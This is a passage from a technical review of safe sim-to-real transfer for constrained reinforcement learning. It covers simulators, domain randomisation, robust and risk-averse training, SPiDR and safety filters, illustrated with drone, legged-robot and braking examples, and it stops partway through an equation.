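Engineers can also train in a fast, simple simulator and check the result in a detailed one. *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019) describes this procedure for drones. The researchers trained policies with their own simple equations, then tested them in the Gazebo simulator, which models the rotors in more detail, and finally on real drones, from smallest to largest.

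Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*. Their training simulator assumes the drone reaches each commanded turning speed within one step. The drone had to fly around four vertical cylinders, each 0.7 metres in radius. The constraint gives most weight to the closest approach in each run, because an average over the run could hide a brief collision.

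Tan and colleagues ran the trained policy along 100 routes in the training simulator and in Gazebo, where the flight software PX4 controlled the simulated drone. The drone's deepest incursion into an obstacle on each route, averaged over the routes, rose from 0.1 millimetres in the training simulator to 18.8 millimetres in Gazebo, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The average increase is small, but the constraint concerns the worst moment of each flight. They attribute the increase to noise and to differences in how the low-level controller responds.

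All incursions are measured at the drone's centre of mass. A drone that extends 15 centimetres from its centre would therefore hit a cylinder while its measured incursion was still zero. To prevent contact, engineers have to enlarge the obstacles by the drone's radius plus a margin for the simulator's error.

The real drone flew a tenth of the Gazebo test cases without any incursions. It then flew a harder circuit of 12 legs through a cluttered centre, where the narrowest gap was 1.01 metres. It reached all 12 goals, with one incursion of 8 centimetres into an obstacle. The obstacles were virtual ones in the policy's input, represented by physical objects, and motion-capture cameras helped supply the drone's position.

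The worst incursion in Gazebo was slightly larger than the worst on the real drone. A 10-centimetre margin added after the Gazebo test would have covered the real incursion, assuming the retrained policy made errors of the same size. But a few dozen flights are too few to show how often a larger error would occur.

### A simple model with a learned correction

Some simulators combine simple equations with a correction learned from data. The basic physics still applies where data are scarce, and the correction accounts for effects that are hard to write down. Roche and colleagues' simulator, for example, uses ordinary equations of motion with a neural network for the drag. Truong and colleagues used a simpler correction in one version of their kinematic simulator: they recorded 6,000 differences between Spot's commanded and actual speeds and added random errors of similar size during training.

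Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, applied a learned correction to a much cruder model. They trained NAO, a small two-legged robot, to walk through a maze without touching the walls, modelling it as a point that moves at whatever speed the policy commands. In a similar simulated task with a four-legged robot, policies trained with such a point model took corners tightly, because a point can turn instantly, and hit the walls when they controlled the robot.

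To correct the simple simulator, the researchers recorded the real robot walking. For each recorded step, they put the simulator in the matching state, gave it the same command and compared its prediction with what the robot did. They then trained a neural network to turn the simulator's prediction into the observed result, and trained the policy in the corrected simulator.

The network also needs the recent history of positions and commands. A NAO that is standing firmly and one that is wobbling after a sharp turn can have the same position and speed, but they will respond differently to the next command. The history helps the network distinguish them, even though the simple model has no variable for balance.

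On the real NAO, the success rate in the maze rose from 27% with the uncorrected model to 73% with the corrected one. Training with randomly varied commands but no correction achieved only 33%. The corrected policies took longer paths, averaging 12.3 metres in successful runs compared with 10.9, which fits with wider turns around corners. The correction used 50 recorded walks, which Deng and colleagues rotated and shifted to create 200.

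Even with a 73% success rate, about one run in four failed. The correction also depends on its data. If the recorded walks included no falls, it would have the same weakness that Singh found in a simulator learned entirely from data.

### Simulators learned from video or rebuilt from real scenes

Learned simulators are also called *world models*, and some learn mainly from video and generate new video. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, including Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive environments, and NVIDIA's Cosmos, which is intended for robots and other physical machines. It lists compounding prediction errors, in which small mistakes grow from one prediction to the next, among the main unsolved problems.

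These models can produce convincing images of impossible motion. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu et al., 2026) gave video generators an initial image and a description, then checked whether the motion they generated obeyed basic mechanics. The videos often put an object's centre of mass in the wrong place, tipped a lever the wrong way or ignored inertia. Ignoring inertia is the most dangerous of these errors for a policy that has to stop before a wall. However realistic the road looks, if a simulated car loses speed too easily, the policy will learn to brake too late.

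Another approach is to rebuild a real scene. World Labs captures the robot, its sensors and the objects around it and turns them into an interactive simulation. In a box-packing task, the company ran the same actions in simulation and on the real robot and reported that the objects moved in closely matching ways. This is a better test than comparing still images because it checks what happens after contact. However, the company has published only its own early results.

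World Labs also reports that its simulated tests predict which policies will do better on real robots. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that the best policy is safe, since every policy might violate the safety constraint. Rankings can also be unreliable. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real results ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 across three simulators. Replacing the object the robot had to pick up changed the success rates within a simulator, but not the ranking of the policies.

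Realistic images do help when a policy relies on colour cameras. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested policies that take camera images and written instructions. Better rendering improved real-world success more than correcting deliberately distorted gravity, friction and bounce. But these experiments measured whether the robot completed its task. Better lighting won't make simulated contact forces more accurate, and a limit on how hard the robot squeezes an object depends directly on those forces.

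A depth camera reduces the need for realistic images because it records shapes and distances but not colour or texture. DiffAero reduced its depth images to 16 by 9 pixels, partly to make simulated and real images more alike. The drone that flew through forests had trained among plain boxes, spheres, cylinders and flat surfaces.

### Which details matter for a given constraint

A constraint can only influence training if the simulator models the quantity it limits and the main causes of changes in that quantity. Other details matter less, and each one adds computing time and another possible error.

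| Constraint | Details to include | Details that often matter less |
|---|---|---|
| A drone keeps its distance from obstacles | Braking strength, response delay, obstacle positions | Individual motor speeds, if the flight controller tracks well |
| A drone never tilts too far | Rotation and the flight controller | Colours and textures |
| A walking robot doesn't touch furniture | Room layout, errors in walking speed | Leg forces, if another controller prevents falls |
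| A walking robot doesn't fall | Foot contact, motor limits, delays | Appearance of the room |
| A power line doesn't overload | Network layout, power flows | Small changes in voltage |
| Voltages stay within limits | Voltage at each point, equipment that controls it | Fine detail in line temperatures |

The choice of simulator also depends on the policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues for judging a simulator by how well the policies trained in it perform in the real world, instead of by its prediction accuracy on a fixed dataset. For safety, the equivalent measure is how much those policies violate their constraints in the real world.

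Some omissions even make a policy perform worse in the simulator than in the real world. In *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), researchers tested whether a policy could stabilise a real drone thrown into the air. The real drone was more stable than the simulated one, probably because the simulator left out air drag and a gyroscopic effect. But the underwater vehicle shows that a policy can also fail when the simulator omits drag or models it badly.

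*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) recommends testing sources of error one at a time and adding detail to the simulator where the policy is most sensitive. The researchers trained a boat to collect floating waste and found that a better model of its propulsion helped more than a better model of sensor noise. They warn that this ranking may not apply to other systems.

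The drone that brakes from 5 m/s needs another 28 centimetres to stop if its real braking is 10% weaker than in the model, but only another 4 or 5 centimetres if its response lag is 10% longer. An engineer with time for only one measurement should therefore measure the braking strength.

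## Which training methods help the constraint hold after transfer?

Engineers can reduce the risk of a constraint violation by correcting the simulator with measurements from the real system. When they don't have enough measurements, they can train the policy for a range of possible systems, or teach it to avoid situations where the simulator is probably wrong. Each method relies on a different assumption about the real system.

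### Calibration and fixed margins

*Calibration* means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its predictions match recordings of the real system. The vehicle that approaches a wall at 20 m/s learned to brake in a simulator with brakes of 8 m/s². Suppose test stops with the real vehicle average 6 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.2 between stops. A policy trained in the corrected simulator starts braking 33.3 metres from the wall instead of 25. But the brakes are weaker than average in about half of all stops, and in those the vehicle still hits the wall, usually at less than 4 m/s.

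The policy therefore needs a margin as well. If it plans for a deceleration of 5.6 m/s², two standard deviations below the average, it brakes 35.7 metres from the wall and hits it in about 2% of stops, assuming decelerations are normally distributed. If all the test stops were on a dry road, even this margin will be far too small on ice.

Engineers can also create the margin by training the policy to a lower cost budget than the real one. This works only if the simulated cost rises as the policy gets closer to danger. The policy that brakes at 25 metres hits the real wall every time, but its simulated cost is zero, so it meets even a budget of zero.

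As and colleagues trained policies for their remote-controlled race car with lower budgets, one set at 7.5 and another at zero. Both sets lowered the cost on the real car, but neither kept it within the limit, partly because the training algorithm didn't find a policy that met a budget of zero. They add that a lower budget applies the same caution in every state, even where the simulator is accurate, so it can reduce performance without preventing violations.

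### Domain randomisation

If engineers know only a range for a parameter, they can use domain randomisation to train the policy across that range. With ξ (xi) for the randomly drawn parameters, the constrained problem becomes

maximise E_ξ[J_ξ(π)] subject to E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] ≤ d

where J_ξ and C_ξ are the policy's expected reward and cost in the simulator with parameters ξ. Both are averages over all the simulators.

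Suppose the simulated brakes vary uniformly between 5 and 9 m/s², a crash has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.1. A vehicle that starts braking D metres from the wall crashes if its brakes are weaker than 200/D. The budget allows crashes in 10% of the simulators, so the policy has to stop safely with any brakes above 5.4 m/s². It therefore starts braking 200/5.4, or about 37, metres from the wall.

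This is a large improvement on 25 metres, at which the vehicle would crash in three quarters of the simulators. But the real vehicle's braking strength is fixed. If its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², it hits the wall at 5.4 m/s on every approach. The 10% is the share of the engineers' random draws in which the brakes are too weak to stop in time, while any particular vehicle crashes either always or never. In a real fleet of 1,000 vehicles whose brakes varied like this, 100 would crash every time.

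The average is a problem even when the range contains the true value. When the range leaves out the true value, or the program randomises the wrong parameter, widening the range may not help. In simulation, As and colleagues varied the race car's throttle setting, first between 0.4 and 0.6, then over wider ranges, the widest being 0.1 to 0.9. Policies trained with each of these ranges violated the constraint when tested in a more detailed simulator.

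### Training for the worst case

A *robust* CMDP replaces the averages with worst cases. The designer chooses an uncertainty set P, the collection of dynamics that the real system might have, and the problem becomes

maximise min over p in P of J_p(π) subject to max over p in P of C_p(π) ≤ d

If P contains all brakes from 5 to 9 m/s² and the budget is below 1, the policy has to start braking 200/5 = 40 metres from the wall. It then never hits the wall as long as the real brakes are in P. If the real brakes slow the vehicle at only 4.5 m/s², it hits the wall at 6.3 m/s.

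The lowest reward and the highest cost can occur under different dynamics. Suppose the vehicle earns more reward the closer it stops to the wall, and its policy is to brake fully at 37 metres. If its brakes deliver 5 m/s², it crashes, which is the worst case for cost. The worst case for reward is 9 m/s², because the vehicle stops almost 15 metres short of the wall. No single simulator produces both worst cases, so engineers can't just find the worst simulator and train there.

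Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, handled this by learning two separate estimates. One predicts the lowest future reward that the uncertainty set allows, and the other the highest future cost. The cost estimate satisfies

V_C(s) = c(s, a) + γ × max over p in P(s, a) of E_p[V_C(s′)]

where a is the policy's action in state s, s′ is the next state, and P(s, a) contains the possible dynamics for that state and action. The Lagrange multiplier then rises whenever the worst-case cost exceeds the budget. Mankowitz and colleagues also describe a version that uses the worst case only for cost and the ordinary expected value for reward. It suits systems where a change in the dynamics affects safety much more than performance.

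The equation for V_C uses the worst dynamics for each state and action separately, an assumption known as *rectangularity*. This makes the worst case much easier to compute but can make it unrealistic. For example, if the uncertainty set includes wind from the left and wind from the right, the policy has to handle a wind that changes direction at every step in whatever way does the most harm.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested their methods only in simulation, on six tasks, changing properties such as the mass of a pole or the length of a walker's thigh. The robust versions of the constrained algorithms performed better under these changes than the ordinary versions.

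### The search for a guaranteed algorithm

Four years later, in their work on model mismatch, Sun and colleagues pointed out that the early methods estimate the worst case for the current policy and then improve the policy as if that worst case were fixed. But the worst case changes with the policy. If an update makes a vehicle switch roads, for example, the slippery patch that matters is now on the new road, so the update may not be the improvement it seemed to be.

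Sun and colleagues' algorithm, RCPO, updates the policy in two stages. It first searches the uncertainty set for the dynamics that give the current policy its lowest reward, and makes a small change to the policy that improves its reward there. It then finds the worst dynamics for the constraint and moves the policy back towards policies that satisfy the constraint under those dynamics. Keeping each change small limits how much the worst-case reward can fall and how far the policy can violate the constraint at every update, but the updates may not lead to the best safe policy.

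Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) looked for that policy in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. They first proved that the Lagrangian method can fail even when the uncertainty set contains only two possible dynamics. In their example, changing the policy's action improves the task score under the first dynamics but worsens constraint satisfaction under the second. The two effects cancel, so the algorithm stops at a suboptimal policy.

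Their algorithm avoids this by never adding the two effects together. It fixes a target for the task score and checks whether any policy can reach it while satisfying the constraint. Each step works only on whichever requirement the policy currently misses by more. The algorithm then raises or lowers the target to find the best one a policy can reach while still satisfying the constraint. They published a proof that this finds a nearly optimal policy for any problem with finitely many states and actions, given suitable estimates of the worst case.

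The proof was wrong, and an erratum now at the top of the paper withdraws the main result. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, give a counterexample to the property the proof relied on. Their example has three states, two actions and two possible dynamics. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1 and another has 0.505, but every small change to the second policy makes it worse. An algorithm that starts at the second policy and improves it in small steps therefore gets stuck, with a worst-case cost about five times that of the first.

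They also prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard, including under rectangularity. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in its size.

This result limits the search for the best policy more than the search for a safe one. In a small problem with a rectangular uncertainty set, standard methods can efficiently compute the worst-case cost of a given policy. Engineers could therefore train a policy by any method and then check it against the whole set, though they would not know whether a better safe policy exists. For a robot with a continuous state and a neural network policy, the worst-case cost can usually only be estimated.

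### Between the average and the worst case

A designer can also choose a level of caution between the average and the worst case. For example, the constraint could apply to the average cost in the worst fifth of the simulators, which in the braking example have brakes between 5 and 5.8 m/s². If crashes are allowed in at most 10% of these simulators, the policy must be safe with any brakes above 5.08 m/s², so it brakes at 39.4 metres.

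| Training rule | Starts braking at | Simulators with a crash | Impact speed with brakes of 5 m/s² | Stops short with brakes of 9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 75% | 12.2 m/s | 2.8 m |
| Average over all simulators | 37.0 m | 10% | 5.4 m/s | 14.8 m |
| Average over the worst fifth | 39.4 m | 2% | 2.5 m/s | 17.1 m |
| Worst case | 40.0 m | 0% | No impact | 17.8 m |

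*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) applies this idea at every step of training. Its method, RAMU, needs only one simulator. For each recorded step, RAMU creates five altered versions of the next state by scaling the change in each coordinate by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. It then estimates the future cost from each version and gives the higher estimates more weight. In the main experiments, the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, from the highest estimate to the lowest. RAMU does the same for reward, but gives the lowest estimate the most weight.

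Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to training against an adversary that can change how likely each altered version is, within limits set by the weights. The adversary can't add a version that the designer left out. For example, if a simulated vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², scaling each change in speed by 0.8 to 1.2 covers braking from 6.4 to 9.6 m/s². A real vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² is outside that range.

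One study compared several methods on five simulated tasks with a budget of 100 unsafe steps out of 1,000. After training, the researchers changed the simulators' physical properties and counted how often the policies still stayed within the budget. Reward and cost in the table are relative to ordinary safe reinforcement learning in the same changed simulators.

| Training method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
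|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with more weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary that sometimes replaces the action | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Domain randomisation helped only when the engineers had correctly guessed which parameter would change. When they randomised a different one, the policies were hardly safer than without any randomisation. With RAMU, they didn't have to guess, because it alters every coordinate of the state. Even so, one policy in five exceeded the budget, so policies trained with any of these methods would still need further tests before use.

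*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) uses a stricter method than RAMU. It trains policies against the worst dynamics in a set, whereas RAMU guards against the worst probabilities. Its policies were safe in 87% of the test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned slightly less reward.

### SPiDR: adding disagreement to the cost

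As and colleagues wanted the convenience of domain randomisation without its habit of underestimating cost. Their method, SPiDR, is short for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization. It penalizes the policy in situations where the randomised simulators make different predictions. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. The policy chooses an action, and one randomised simulator computes the next state, the reward and the cost.
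2. A group of n other simulators, with different random parameters, starts from the same state and takes the same action.
3. The program calculates the variance of each coordinate of the n predicted states and adds the variances together. The sum, v, measures the disagreement.
4. It replaces the cost c with c + w × v, where the weight w sets the degree of caution.
5. The run continues from the state that the first simulator computed.

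Engineers can then train the policy on the new cost with an ordinary algorithm for constrained problems and keep most of their existing software. As and colleagues used SPiDR with two learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, and three ways of enforcing the constraint.

In the braking example, the penalty favors braking early and gently, which leaves the policy some braking strength in reserve. Suppose five simulators have brakes of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 m/s², and the policy acts 50 times a second. While the vehicle coasts, all five predict the same speed, so the variance v is zero. After one step of full braking, their predictions range from 19.82 to 19.90 m/s, and v is 0.0008. At half strength, the differences are half as large, so v is a quarter of that, 0.0002. Braking at half strength takes about twice as many steps, so the total penalty over the whole stop is half as large.

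In a simulated task where a cart has to swing up a pole, the disagreement grew with the force of the action and was highest when the pole was nearly upright. Caution makes sense there because a small error determines which way the pole falls.

### Results on the race car and the Go1

In tests by As and colleagues, SPiDR's policies stayed within the budget on both machines where ordinary domain randomisation had exceeded it. On the car, the cost of hitting an obstacle was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions counted more against the budget. SPiDR also did better at the car's task, because its slower policies stopped at the target while the others often overshot it.

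Every policy on the Go1 received the same sequences of walking commands, and SPiDR stayed within the budget with both SAC and PPO. It lost about as much reward as domain randomisation did when moving from simulation to reality, so its extra caution had no obvious effect on the walking.

On the Go1, a walking robot, RAMU's policies followed the commands in only about 12% of the trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. RAMU's scaling of each change by up to 20% wasn't enough to prepare the robot for the real world. But the comparison favours SPiDR, because RAMU's policies were trained in a single simulator with its default settings. RAMU might transfer better in combination with domain randomisation, according to As and colleagues, who didn't test this.

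With only five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1, these results say little about rare failures.

As and colleagues also ran sim-to-sim tests on six tasks. SPiDR met the constraint in all six, while ordinary training and domain randomisation violated it in all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on four of the tasks, which come from the benchmark family that Queeney and Benosman used. As and colleagues also measured how much the expected cost rose between training and testing. The average penalty was larger than this rise in every task, though only just for a walking humanoid.

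The method needs only a small group of simulators. As and colleagues varied the group's size from 1 to 128 on three tasks, and every policy trained with 8 or more simulators met the constraint. Using up to 32 added very little training time. In a version of the pole task where the policy received only camera images, training took 33 minutes instead of 30. The program calculated the disagreement from the exact simulated state, which is available during training even if the policy doesn't receive it.

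### Errors that all the simulators share

As and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a penalised cost stays within the real-world cost budget if the penalty is large enough to cover the largest distance between the randomised simulators and reality. That distance is unknown, so their method, SPiDR, uses the disagreement among simulators instead, and the two can be very different. For example, if every simulated vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the real one brakes at 6 m/s², there is no disagreement among the simulators, so the penalty is zero.

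A second theorem connects the two quantities. For any given state and action, with a chosen probability,

largest distance to reality ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where n is the number of simulators in the group. The last two terms shrink as n grows. The term with ε doesn't, because ε is an assumed limit on how far the real dynamics are from the mixture of all the randomised simulators. As and colleagues describe it as irreducible model mismatch. The theorem therefore leaves shared errors to an assumption, and the disagreement covers only the rest.

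The assumption can easily fail. The theorem measures ε by a distance that becomes infinite if the real system can do something that has zero probability in the mixture. For example, if the simulated brakes decelerate at 5 to 9 m/s² without noise, a real vehicle whose brakes decelerate at 4.5 m/s² makes the distance infinite.

The theorem also assumes that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount. The penalty is then never zero, so a large enough weight w can offset even an error that all the predictions share. But the penalty then works as a fixed margin, and engineers need to know the size of the error to choose w.

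In As and colleagues' example, every simulator underestimates the risks of the bold and the cautious action equally, and only the cautious action meets the real budget. The simulated next states vary almost equally after either action (the variance is 0.2500 for the cautious one and 0.2499 for the bold one), so their disagreement gives no reason to prefer the cautious action.

With a risk error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the cautious action's simulated cost is 0.99 below the budget. The penalty uses up exactly this difference when its weight w satisfies 0.25w = 0.99, or w = 3.96. SPiDR works in this example only if the engineer happens to choose that weight. With a smaller weight, the policy still takes the bold action some of the time and exceeds the real budget, and with a larger one, no policy meets the simulated constraint.

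The experiments are more encouraging than the example. In the simulated race car task, all the training simulators used a simple bicycle model that leaves out how tyres grip the road, while the test simulator included tyre forces and a detailed motor. SPiDR was the only method that met the constraint, even though all its training simulators shared the same error. In the other five tasks, the test also varied at least one property that training had held fixed, such as the length of a walker's torso.

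The most likely explanation is that known and unknown errors tend to be large in the same situations. The randomised simulators' predictions differ most when the car accelerates hard, which is also when tyre slip matters most. Penalising those differences makes the car drive more gently, and so also protects it from tyre slip. This will often be true of fast-moving machines, but not always. If the real floor had an oil patch that no simulator contained, the predictions for a car driving gently across it would agree as closely as anywhere else, so the penalty wouldn't discourage the car from crossing it.

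### Choosing the weight

SPiDR's safety also depends on the penalty weight w. As and colleagues first estimate the typical disagreement in simulation and choose w so that the penalty is about as large as an ordinary cost. They then test policies on the real system, starting with the largest weight and lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget. If the first weight is high enough, the first real trial is safe, and later trials are needed only to improve performance. But each reduction brings the real machine closer to an unsafe policy, so the engineer has to recognize when to stop before the policy exceeds the budget.

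Tangri and Calliess followed this procedure in 2026 on three simulated benchmarks, using a second simulator in place of the real system. SPiDR's policies stayed safe on all three, but only after tuning for each one.

| Task | Weight suggested by the rule of thumb | Weight after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Running without exceeding a speed limit | 7 | 0.1 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 0.66 | 0.1 |
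| Crossing a frozen lake | 120 | 5 |

The tuned weights were about 7 to 70 times smaller than the suggested ones. On the frozen lake, no policy could meet the simulated constraint with the suggested weight, so training would only have reduced the penalised cost, regardless of the task reward. To choose a weight, Tangri and Calliess ran policies with several candidate values in the test environment and kept the one that earned the most reward among those with the fewest unsafe policies. On a real machine, some of those trials could have caused damage. SPiDR makes zero-shot transfer safer, but finding a good weight for a new machine probably requires some careful trials on it.

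### Disturbing the policy's actions

Engineers can also prepare a policy for unknown dynamics by altering its actions during training. If the policy commands full braking and the program applies only 75% of it, brakes capable of 8 m/s² deliver only 6 m/s². The policy learns to start braking at 33.3 metres, with no change to the simulator's physics.

The kind of disturbance used in training matters. Suppose the program instead reduces the braking by a new random amount between 0 and 25% at each step. A stop takes about 140 steps, so the reductions average out to 12.5% and the vehicle slows at almost exactly 7 m/s² every time. The policy learns to brake at about 28.6 metres, and with real brakes of 6 m/s² it hits the wall at 7.6 m/s. To prepare a policy for a lasting change, training needs a lasting disturbance or an adversary that chooses the most harmful one. In Queeney and Benosman's comparison,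 training with an adversary that replaced 5% of the actions with the most harmful ones made 82% of the policies safe.

*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) combines a robust policy with further learning in the new environment. It belongs to a line of research in which one policy protects another. In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a *guide* first learns to explore safely in a controlled environment, where it receives the cost but no reward. A *student* then learns the actual task where violations are no longer acceptable. The guide helps choose actions at first, and training pulls the student towards the guide's behaviour until the student becomes reliable.

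Zubia and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind are safe only if the dynamics that matter for safety stay the same in the new environment. A guide that learned to brake at 25 metres can't protect a student whose brakes are weaker. So they make the policy robust in the controlled environment before transferring it. They prove that the transfer is then safe under an assumption they call mild, and in their experiments the policies remained safe after the dynamics changed.

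*Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (2024) compares several ways of making a guide robust: adding random noise to its actions, having an adversary alter them, and rewarding varied behaviour. Guides trained with disturbed actions tended to have lower worst-case costs without performing worse overall. In difficult new environments, some robust guides allowed the student to learn without any violations, but no ordinary guide did.

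Disturbing a policy's actions in simulation can only imitate changes that some action could cause. A weaker brake has the same effect as a weaker command, so the method covers it well. But if a vehicle's policy controls only the throttle and brakes, no disturbance of its commands will push the simulated vehicle sideways as a gust of wind would. The guide-and-student method gives up zero-shot transfer, because the student is still learning when it is deployed, and its early safety depends entirely on the guide.

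### What each method gives up

Calibrating the simulator reduces performance the least, because a policy trained in a more accurate simulator needs a smaller safety margin. But it requires real trials, which engineers have to repeat as the machine wears.

Domain randomisation and worst-case training trade safety against performance differently when some conditions are rare. Suppose engineers add icy roads, with a deceleration of 3 m/s², to 1% of the simulators. With the average constraint, the braking point moves only from 37.0 to 37.3 metres, and on real ice the vehicle hits the wall at 13 m/s. Worst-case training moves the braking point from 40 to 66.7 metres on all roads, which prevents the crash on ice but reduces performance everywhere else. For a hazard that could kill someone, braking earlier is usually the better choice.

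Caution doesn't always lower the reward. When Queeney and Benosman tested policies in simulators with changed dynamics, every robust method earned more than ordinary safe learning, because a policy that can't handle new dynamics also does its task badly. Among the robust methods, though, the safer RAMU policies earned less than domain randomisation over the right parameter, which earned the most (1.08 versus 1.14 times the reward of ordinary safe learning).

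SPiDR's theorem does not cover reward. As and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. The loss of reward was small on their two robots. In Tangri and Calliess's benchmarks, SPiDR earned less reward than their own method, which tests each new policy against real data instead of penalizing uncertainty.

A policy with memory can give up less performance for safety. As and colleagues note that the best policy under domain randomisation generally depends on the history of the run, although they trained policies that see only the current state. A vehicle with memory could tap its brakes for a tenth of a second when it is 75 metres from the wall. The tap would slow it by less than 1 m/s and reveal how strongly it can brake, so it could start braking 67 metres from the wall on ice and 25 metres from it on a good road.

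## What can protect the real system when the simulator was wrong?

Engineers can add protection to the real machine after training. A safety filter can block a dangerous action before the machine carries it out, and engineers can use measurements from real runs to correct the policy. Both methods require engineers to know something beforehand, such as the weakest the brakes could be or one policy that is already safe.

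### How a safety filter works

A safety filter, like the supervisor program on Evans and colleagues' racing car, predicts the state that each proposed action would lead to. If that state is in a safe set, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise, it sends a backup action.

The vehicle that approaches a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. The safe set contains every state from which full braking stops it in time. Suppose it is 25.3 metres from the wall and the policy, which acts 50 times a second, proposes to coast. One step of coasting would bring the vehicle 0.4 metres closer, to 24.9 metres, which is outside the safe set. The filter brakes fully instead, and the vehicle stops 0.3 metres from the wall.

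A collision can become unavoidable before a robot touches anything, so *SAFTER* (2026) uses a filter that checks whether a backup action could still bring the robot to safety within a fixed number of steps. Policies trained with the filter still performed well on the training maps when the researchers switched it off, so it had also shaped what they learned. *SAFTER* then tested navigation with unfamiliar obstacle layouts, in simulation and on a real robot. New layouts are a different problem from wrong dynamics, though. If the robot can't brake as hard as expected, the backup action could fail even on a familiar map.

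A filter can also intervene gradually. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, survey filters built on a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it has to shrink. Among the allowed actions, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

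The vehicle, like the point-mass drone, has h = d − v²/(2a), where d is distance, v is speed and a is braking strength. When the vehicle brakes at u, h changes at a rate of −v + vu/a. With α(h) = h per second, the condition becomes u ≥ a(1 − h/v). At 20 m/s, the vehicle does not have to brake at 45 metres from the wall, but it must brake at 4 m/s² or more at 35 metres and at the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres. A policy that already brakes harder than this keeps complete control.

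### When the filter has the same error

Both filters depend on a value for the braking strength. If that value comes from the simulator, the filter fails along with the policy. If the real brakes can manage only 6 m/s², the vehicle that starts braking 25.3 metres from the wall hits it at 9.8 m/s. The gradual filter does better because it starts earlier, but if the brakes deliver only three quarters of each command, the vehicle still hits the wall at about 6 m/s. Guerrier and colleagues count this dependence on a model among the main limitations of basic barrier functions.

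A *robust* filter assumes the worst case in a known range, as worst-case training does. With a = 5 m/s², it requires full braking from 40 metres, so on every approach it overrides a policy that learned to brake later, even if the real brakes are excellent.

Brunke and colleagues describe a related technique from control theory. A planner uses the ordinary model but with tighter limits, and a separate controller keeps the real state inside a "tube" around the planned path. If the tube extends 2 metres to each side, the planner treats a wall as 2 metres closer than it is, so the real vehicle stays clear of it. This works as long as the real disturbances stay within the bounds used to set the tube's width.

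An *adaptive* filter instead estimates the braking strength from recent stops. After several stops at 6 m/s², it can delay braking until the vehicle is 33.3 metres from the wall. If the next stop is on ice, where the vehicle decelerates at only 3 m/s², it will hit the wall at 14 m/s. According to Brunke and colleagues, adaptive control requires the form of the uncertainty to be known in advance and tends to overfit the latest observations. A safer design would start by assuming the worst case and relax that assumption only as far as the measurements justify, keeping the icy setting whenever ice is possible.

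A correct model doesn't help if the filter gets wrong readings. If the filter and the policy share a distance sensor that reads a metre too far, both use the wrong distance, so the filter needs its own sensor or a margin for the error. Delays matter too. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, warns that after transfer a policy may keep succeeding at its task while its safety interventions come too late on the real hardware. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) points out that no controller can pull a robot back the instant it reaches a safety boundary. The safety controller has to take over earlier, by a margin that depends on the real robot's reaction time.

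### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real: learning the filter

Nobody can write down by hand the safe set for a robot that navigates unfamiliar rooms by camera. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2023) trained a filter for such a robot along with its policy. A *performance policy* steers the robot toward the goal, and a *backup policy* only avoids obstacles. A third neural network, the safety critic, estimates how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy.

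The critic learns a value Q that satisfies

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ max( g(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) )

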